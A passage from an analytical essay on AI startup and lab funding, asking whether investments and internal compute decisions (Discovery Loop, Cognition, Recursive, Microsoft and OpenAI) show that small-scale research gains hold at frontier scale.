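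| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | $1.1 billion in its first large round | no product |
| Discovery Loop, December 2026 | $1.2 billion, valuation not disclosed | a count of automated experiments, without detailed results |
| Cognition, December 2026 | over $3 billion at $78 billion | yearly revenue rate above $1.4 billion |

Reflection AI's valuation had risen 15-fold in seven months, according to StartupCafe's *Goana după AI*. The company wanted to be an open alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of its founders had helped create AlphaGo. Ineffable Intelligence also has a founder from that project, David Silver, and its backers include a British government fund.

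Jeff Dean, who had described how Google tests ideas at increasing scale, started Discovery Loop in August 2026 to automate the whole experimental cycle. According to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*, the company sought $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion, and within weeks was reportedly seeking more money at $50 billion. It had published nothing in between that would explain the fivefold increase in valuation.

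By December the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. It hasn't said how large the experiments were or how many of the improvements lasted. Dean also said each of the team's 43 members was at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that he gave no data.

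Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026) counted over $3 billion invested in companies working on self-improving AI in the six months to October, and found that none had yet completed the loop in which AI builds better AI. It overstated the case in saying that Recursive had no verifiable results, since the company had released its winning code in June. Those results came from very small models, however, and nobody has published a frontier-scale success from any of these companies.

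### What moved the money

Early results can't have brought in Thiel's investment in DeepMind or the main investment in Recursive, because both investments came before the results. When a result did come first, something else usually changed at about the same time. Between Microsoft's refusal in 2017 and its investment in 2019, OpenAI moved towards language models, set up a company that could take investment and lost its main donor, while Google pulled ahead. It is therefore impossible to know whether Microsoft would have invested in 2019 without GPT-2.

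Revenue explains some recent funding better than research does. Cognition's valuation rose 63% between September and December 2026, from $48 billion to $78 billion. Its annualized revenue rose by at least 55% over the same period, according to Reuters' *AI startup Cognition valued at US$78 billion in $3 billion funding round*. Revenue growth alone could therefore account for most of the increase in valuation.

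Scaling laws gave companies a reason to pay for larger runs even without a new method. Doubts about further scaling can also lead investors to fund other approaches. Huxiu reports that many investors in self-improving AI think the returns from bigger pretraining runs are diminishing and want an early stake in whatever replaces them. They could hold that view without any evidence that a particular small-scale gain holds at larger scale.

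Investors can sensibly accept a high valuation even if they think a company's approach will almost certainly fail. Suppose a company like Recursive would be worth $100 billion if its approach worked and nothing if it failed. An investor who bought in at $4.65 billion would break even on average if the chance of success were about 5%, ignoring the long wait and later share sales.

Funding would be better evidence if good methods got it much more often than bad ones. Suppose 10% of proposed methods would work at frontier scale, and investors fund 60% of those and 40% of the rest. A funded method would then have a 14% chance of working, compared with 64% for a method that passed the fairly good small test in the earlier example. These percentages are invented, but a small gap in funding rates is plausible because early funding goes largely to well-known founders, and a founder's fame is a poor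 guide to how a method's performance changes with compute.

### Compute inside a laboratory

A research team at a large laboratory usually gets the chips for a bigger test from its managers rather than an outside investor, and it competes with other teams for them. Those managers can look at the experiments themselves and ask for another run at an intermediate size, and a bad choice delays their other projects. Their decisions, which outsiders rarely see, should therefore be better evidence than a funding round of whether early gains hold at larger scale.

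The few decisions that have become public show managers making mistakes as well. When OpenAI was asking Microsoft for hundreds of millions of dollars of compute to play Dota 2, it was about to develop the first GPT model, which it trained for a month on eight chips. The GPT method had the better future, though it needed far less compute to get started. Laboratories later used infrastructure from game projects to build language models, after which Scott admitted in 2019 that he had been wrong to dismiss such projects as stunts.

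Scott wrote that Microsoft had very smart people working on search, vision and speech, but that the deep-learning groups within those teams were very small and had limited ambitions. He thought that even with more resources, they would need time to learn how to work at scale. Microsoft was several years behind in this experience, which was part of the case for paying OpenAI. Its failure to fund research internally therefore helped lead to one of the largest outside investments of the period.

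These details are public because of lawsuits. The documents in Musk's case against OpenAI were selected to support his side, and they show much more about what executives wrote to one another than about how either company divided its chips. A proper test of the investment version would need a lab's full list of requests for more compute, including those it refused, with the small-scale result behind each request and the outcome of every larger run.
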